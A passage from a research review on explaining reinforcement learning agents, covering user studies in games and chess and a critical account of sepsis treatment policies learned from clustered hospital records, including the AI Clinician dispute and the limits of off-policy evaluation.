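The sentences come from templates built on concepts that experts defined. In Connect 4, where players drop tokens into columns and try to get four in a row, the concepts include blocking an opponent's win and controlling the centre. In Lunar Lander, they include slowing down and reducing tilt. The program's first choice of sentence was right about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in Lunar Lander.

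Participants played three scored games, watched a well-trained agent with or without explanations, and then played three more. Connect 4 had 75 participants in five groups, and Lunar Lander had 105 in seven. The researchers compared the change in each player's average reward per move.

In Connect 4, people who read the program's explanations improved more than people who got no information, only the agent's move, or the move with its estimated value. They did about as well as people who read error-free explanations. In Lunar Lander, the same kind of explanation didn't help. Actions follow one another quickly in that game, and "slows the lander" applies at almost every step. Das and colleagues therefore removed concepts that didn't matter immediately and merged repeated steps into one sentence, for example saying that the lander would alternate its left and right engines for the next four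 steps to reduce tilt. People who read these revised explanations improved more than people who read the original ones or none.

Two aspects of the study design limit what the scores show. The reward functions give credit for the concepts named in the explanations, so Connect 4 players could raise their scores by making more rows of three without winning more games. Blocking an opponent's win is also good advice whatever the agent's reason for the move. The players probably learned something about the game, but the researchers didn't test whether players could predict what the agent would do.

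### Chess concepts without names

State2Explanation starts from concepts that already have names, whereas Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from unnamed features in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

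The researchers took positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They recorded the network's activity along the continuation that AlphaZero chose, $z_t^{+}$, and along worse ones, $z_t^{-}$. They then looked for a direction $v$ with few nonzero entries such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$. Such a direction represents something that the better continuation has more of. With the inequality reversed, it represents something that AlphaZero avoids.

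Many of these directions represent ideas that players already know, or fit only one position. The researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others, with training on random positions as a comparison. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
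- **Novelty.** They kept a direction only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on three or four concepts each. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles. They never saw a label for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

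| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king so much that AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster's score on the concept behind this puzzle rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

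Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The mix of gains, ties and losses implies a standard error of roughly 0.3 or more, so the gain is less certain than reported.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They included a comparison condition for the early version of AlphaZero but not for the grandmasters, so they did not test whether AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped the grandmasters as much. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The researchers raise this possibility but think top players are less susceptible to it. The new puzzles may also have been easier, since chance decided which puzzles came first and there were only four per concept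 each time.

If interpreting a feature means both stating its meaning and using it to predict the agent, the grandmasters' results give some evidence only that people can do the second. The researchers described the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but they concede that it isn't immediately clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. People may therefore be able to learn a feature from examples before anyone has named it, but they would find it hard to use it in a written explanation.

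### Reading a policy summary

People have usually already named the features in a policy summary, so the question is whether readers can work with the summary as a whole. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) compared two summaries of robot teams. One gives each robot its own abstract policy graph. The other, which the paper introduces, records which robots do each task and which tasks must come first. For nine robots and seven tasks, the graphs had 534 boxes in total and the new summary had eight, but the graphs covered 100 episodes and the new summary only one.

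Twenty people used both kinds of summary to answer questions such as whether one task must always come before another. On average, they got 4.25 of 6 questions right with the new summary and 3.1 with the graphs. The graphs were at a disadvantage because readers had to compare several of them to identify cooperation between robots, so the result doesn't show that a graph of a single agent is hard to read. Participants also saw the new summary as a table and a list of rules, and could read some answers almost directly from them, as in CausalXRL's study with eight players.

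The ratings hardly reflected this difference. Of seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness got a significantly higher rating with the new summary, even though people already knew their scores when they gave the ratings. Boggess and colleagues suggest that this was because the graphs' flowchart layout felt familiar.

In their second study, 21 people read answers to "when", "why not" and "what next" questions about the robots. For "why not", they saw a failed task with an explanation and then predicted what would happen on a new map. This is a stronger test because they couldn't copy the answer from the explanation. People did better with the new method on all three kinds of question, and this time they also rated it higher on all seven scales. The new method's answers distinguished conditions that must hold from those that may matter, while the comparison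 method listed every condition as certain.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared summaries written by a language model with video clips of an agent's behaviour. People preferred the written summaries and were at least as good at identifying an agent from them as from the videos.

### When ratings and performance differ

People can be satisfied with useless explanations. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which sound relevant but contain no useful information. Neither satisfaction nor ratings of explanatory power differed significantly between the two. The researchers also had trouble showing the expected advantage over a group given no explanations, perhaps because reading explanations annoyed people.

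*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports a similar null result. Satisfaction with the practice session didn't differ significantly among 189 people who received useful explanations, placebic ones or none ($p = 0.099$). This makes satisfaction a poor substitute for a test of understanding, although a result so close to the usual threshold leaves room for a modest effect on satisfaction.

Satisfaction and performance can also rise together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people had to work out why an agent was having trouble and put together the reason from lists of objects and verbs. The explanations came from a learned model of how the environment changes.

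| Change to the environment | Found the cause with explanations | Found the cause without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| An essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |

People with explanations were also more satisfied, but nearly three quarters of them failed to find the cause when the change was a removed object. The satisfaction scores combine answers about the explanations in general, so a designer can't use them to detect a weakness in one kind of case.

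*ReShap* measures understanding and trust separately. Participants first use a readable version of the policy to work out by hand what the agent would do at given moments in an Atari game. They then watch pairs of clips, one from the original policy and one from the readable version, and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. Success in the first task would show that people can follow the readable version, but not necessarily that they can predict the original agent.

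## Hospital records: treatment policies built on clustered patient states

Hospital records show what doctors measured, what they did, and whether the patient survived, but not the patient's full condition or what another treatment would have achieved. Researchers working only from these records therefore can't compare an agent's learned state with the true one, or run its policy to see how well it does, as they could in a simulator.

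Much of the work on hospital records concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The wrong dose of either can harm the patient, and doctors vary widely in how they use them.

### From 48 variables to 750 states

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, learned a dosing policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston, recorded in the MIMIC-III research database. For each patient, they summarised 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results, earlier illnesses and treatment so far, in four-hour blocks.

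They then used k-means clustering to group the blocks into $k = 750$ states. This method places $k$ centres among the data, assigns each block to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its blocks, and repeats the last two steps. Two more states stand for survival and death. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors give 25 possible treatments.

For every state and treatment, the program counted which state came next and turned the counts into probabilities. It added 100 points for survival and subtracted 100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99. It then used policy iteration to find the exact optimal policy for these probabilities and rewards. Policy iteration calculates the value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to its best treatment, and repeats until no treatment changes. The program could choose only treatments that doctors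 had given at least five times in that state.

Without clustering, even two levels per variable would give 281 trillion states, most of which would never appear in any hospital's records. The clustered table has 14 million transition probabilities, which a computer can handle easily. The data are still sparse, since the 13,666 training admissions, at about 14 blocks each, provide roughly 260 blocks per state, or about ten for each treatment in each state.

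The researchers tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

The estimate looks too high. A patient who survives a stay of 14 blocks contributes about 88 points after discounting. If stays in the test hospitals were about that long, a value of 84.5 would mean that only 2% of patients died, compared with the 16% who actually died in hospital.

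### Two patients in one state

Each state has a cluster number but no clinical name, so a doctor can't tell from the number 517 what is wrong with a patient. Komorowski and colleagues did find that the states reflected patients' diagnoses and medical history to some extent.

Clustering can also hide an important difference among many unimportant ones. Suppose two patients are identical except that one's blood pressure is three standard deviations lower. The squared distance between them is 9. If the 48 variables were independent, the squared distance between two random patients would be about 96, because each variable contributes 2 on average. The first two patients could therefore easily share a state, even though one of them may be in shock.

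Other differences between patients are missing from the clustering program's data. In this invented example, 300 patients have the same measurements and therefore the same state. Of these, 200 are dehydrated and 100 have weak hearts. The recorded variables don't show this difference, but the doctors often notice it.

| Patients | Survival with fluids | Survival with vasopressors | Number given fluids | Number given vasopressors |
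|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydrated | 90% | 70% | 180 | 20 |
| Weak heart | 50% | 80% | 20 | 80 |

Of the 200 patients who received fluids, 172 survived, or 86%. Of the 100 who received vasopressors, 78 survived. The program therefore recommends fluids for everyone in this state and predicts 86% survival. If doctors followed this advice, 77% would survive, compared with 83% under the doctors' own choices. A patient with a weak heart would get the same recommendation as a dehydrated one, and the explanation would be that fluids work well in this state.

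Merging states can lose value even when the averages in the table are accurate. Here the weak heart, a hidden cause that statisticians call a confounder, also biases those averages.

### A recommendation based on six patients

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and compared its advice with patients' medical notes. In one state with nearly normal measurements, doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid, just enough to keep the line open, and no vasopressor. The AI Clinician recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, a choice doctors had made in only 6 of 632 cases.

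All six of those patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the usual treatment. But even at the others' 92% survival rate, there would have been a 60% chance that all six survived. The policy did not account for the small sample.

One woman in this state was recovering well from heart surgery. Her doctors had seen signs of fluid in her lungs and were gently removing fluid, while the policy would have given her more fluid. In another case, a man died after doctors found advanced lung cancer, although all five of the model's simulations predicted that he would survive under its policy. The states did not include information about the surgery or the tumour.

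Such recommendations were common. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment. These states account for 26% of the transitions in the training data. Each recommendation was based on an average of 6.4 observations. In 99 of these states, doctors usually gave no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87.

The table helped expose these problems because anyone with the data can look up a state and count the patients its recommendation is based on. This is much harder when a neural network acts on continuous features.

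### Estimating a policy's value without using it

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value by weighted importance sampling. In its basic form, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $G_i$ is the discounted reward of patient $i$, and the weight $w_i$ compares how likely the new policy and the doctors were to choose the treatments that the patient received. Patients count for more if their doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. The AI Clinician's evaluation gave the recommended treatment a probability of 99% and the other 24 a total of 1%. If these share the 1% equally, a single departure from the advice can divide a patient's weight by about 2,400.

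This formula also uses the states $s_t$, so a poorly defined state can distort the test as well as the policy. In the example with 300 patients, the estimate for always giving fluids would use only the 200 who received them and again come to 86%.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined such estimates on the same database. Three of the AI Clinician's creators co-wrote it. With 750 clusters and a policy that always takes its recommended action, only about 25 of 3,855 test patients had any weight. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 blocks instead of 13. Under one estimator, a policy of never treating anyone scored highest, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need no treatment.

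The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the advice is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for a learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three plots had the same U shape, with mortality lowest at a gap of zero. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, which alone can produce this pattern.

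Their most worrying result for explanation is that the learned policy changes with the random starting point. They divided the data into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times from different starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. An explanation that refers to a patient's state therefore depends partly on chance. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 clusterings and kept the model with the best lower bound on its estimated value, but that doesn't make the boundaries between its states any more meaningful.

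### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised both the evaluation and the patient states. They trained their own version on 5,366 patients and showed a case in which blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while the policy recommended no treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this was a different model, trained only on patients who had received both treatments, and that one selected case proves little. They also stressed that their system was a proof of concept, far from ready for clinical use. The table gives their answers to the main objections.

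| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| In most of the 500 models, giving no drugs scored better than the doctors. | That estimate counts only the healthiest patients. The AI policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so it doesn't gain from the same bias. |
| Nobody has shown that the table of transitions fits the data. | Simulated patients had a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and stays of 14.51 blocks, against 14.42. |
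| Blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours, so the block shows a normal average together with a vasopressor. | Four hours is "quite coarse", but it was a compromise with the available data. |
| The policy ignores short-term goals such as blood pressure. | Survival matters more to patients, and trials of different blood-pressure targets found no difference in mortality. |
| The analysis of which variables matter doesn't explain individual decisions. | This is true. It was meant to compare the policy with doctors' behaviour overall. |

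The reply about giving no drugs explains the odd result, but it also confirms that the estimator can rank a bad policy above the doctors. The transitions fit less convincingly than the two averages suggest. Ji and colleagues found that the model ended too many stays early, even though the average length looked right. Real stays often reached the data's 20-block limit, and the program treated this cut-off as the patient leaving.

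The last concession matters most for explanation. The 2018 article described its treatment decisions as individualised and clinically interpretable, but knowing which variables matter across all patients doesn't explain why a particular patient should get a particular dose.

### Learning a state from the patient's history

The clusters mostly describe one block at a time, so a patient who is getting better can share a state with one who is getting worse. Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, compared seven encoders on 19,418 patients from MIMIC-III. Six summarise the patient's history, and the seventh, a plain autoencoder, encodes only the current block. Each encoder learned to predict the next 33 measurements from its learned state and the treatment. The researchers then trained a policy on each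 kind of state, ruling out treatments that doctors rarely chose, and estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling.

| Encoder | Lowest prediction error | Features | Estimated value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled dynamics module | 0.465 | 128 | below the plain autoencoder's |
| Recurrent network | 0.466 | 64 | above the plain autoencoder's |
| Approximate information state | 0.468 | 64 | above the plain autoencoder's |
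| ODE-RNN | 0.470 | 32 | below the plain autoencoder's |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.480 | 64 | baseline |
| Neural controlled differential equation | 0.489 | 32 | highest by far |
| Deep signature transform | 0.586 | 64 | below the plain autoencoder's |

The encoder that best predicted the next measurements produced a weak policy, while the best policy came from the second-worst predictor. That encoder updates its state continuously as measurements arrive, which suits records taken at irregular times. Prediction accuracy may be a poor guide to how useful a state is for choosing treatments. But the policy values come from the same fragile kind of estimate as before, so errors in them could also explain the mismatch.

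Killian and colleagues also tried to make the features correlate with three standard scores of how ill a patient is, which would give doctors at least one familiar quantity to look for. In most of the encoders the team plotted, patients who died became easier to tell apart from survivors, but neither the predictions nor the policies improved.

*Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, 2025) attributes that disappointing result to unstable training. Gao retrained the differential-equation encoder on the same patients and stopped while its losses were low and steady. The resulting policy had an estimated value of 0.92 on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival. The recorded survival rate of 90.8% corresponds to 0.82 on that scale, without discounting. When training went on too long, the estimate fell to almost exactly zero. The stable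 version's features had an average correlation of about 0.45 with the severity scores. Gao reports that including the scores improved the policy after all.

These figures are probably optimistic, since Gao selected the training settings by their estimated value and reported results on validation patients. The value near zero is hard to take literally, because it would mean that, after weighting, half of the patients died. Gao calls it a complete failure of the estimate.

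Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested the length of the blocks by training encoders and policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall when a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour guided training, but not with another training setup. This gives some support to Jeter and colleagues' objection. But shorter steps make evaluation harder, because an 80-hour record contains 80 decisions with one-hour steps and only 20 with four-hour steps, and every additional decision is another chance for the doctors and the policy to disagree.

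Newer work changes what the state contains. In *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers represent each patient's data as a graph that changes over time. They see potential in this approach but found learning good states complicated. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) returns to clustering, but uses it to sort patients into risk groups on admission, which mean more to a doctor than a numbered state such as 517.

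*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to the problem of the weak heart. Its simulated sepsis patients have a small set of clinical variables plus a hidden one that determines how each patient's illness develops and responds to treatment, so two patients with the same measurements can react differently to the same dose.

### What only a new test can show

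Hospital records are useful for detecting a bad state representation, such as one that predicts poorly, changes when the clustering is rerun, or leads to recommendations based on only six patients. But they can't prove that a state is sufficient, because they may lack the variable that would show it isn't. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend asking clinicians whether a state leaves out anything they would need for the decision.

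*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag that shows how misleading a retrospective estimate can be. In a sepsis simulator, they hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program. The resulting policy got favourable estimates from both importance sampling and the learned model, but it did badly when they ran it in the simulator. With real records, researchers would have seen only the favourable estimates.

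Some newer studies show the advice to clinicians. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's dose suggestions in an experiment with 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared clinicians who saw AI advice with others who didn't. It recorded whether they chose a treatment that the AI had mentioned, one with neighbouring doses, or something else. Such experiments can show how advice changes decisions, but not whether patients do better. The 2026 study estimated the value of its AI's recommendations from held-out records.

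*Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, still calls for prospective evaluation before hospitals use such policies. Randomizing which patients' doctors receive a policy's advice would keep hidden causes, such as a weak heart, from biasing the comparison with other patients.
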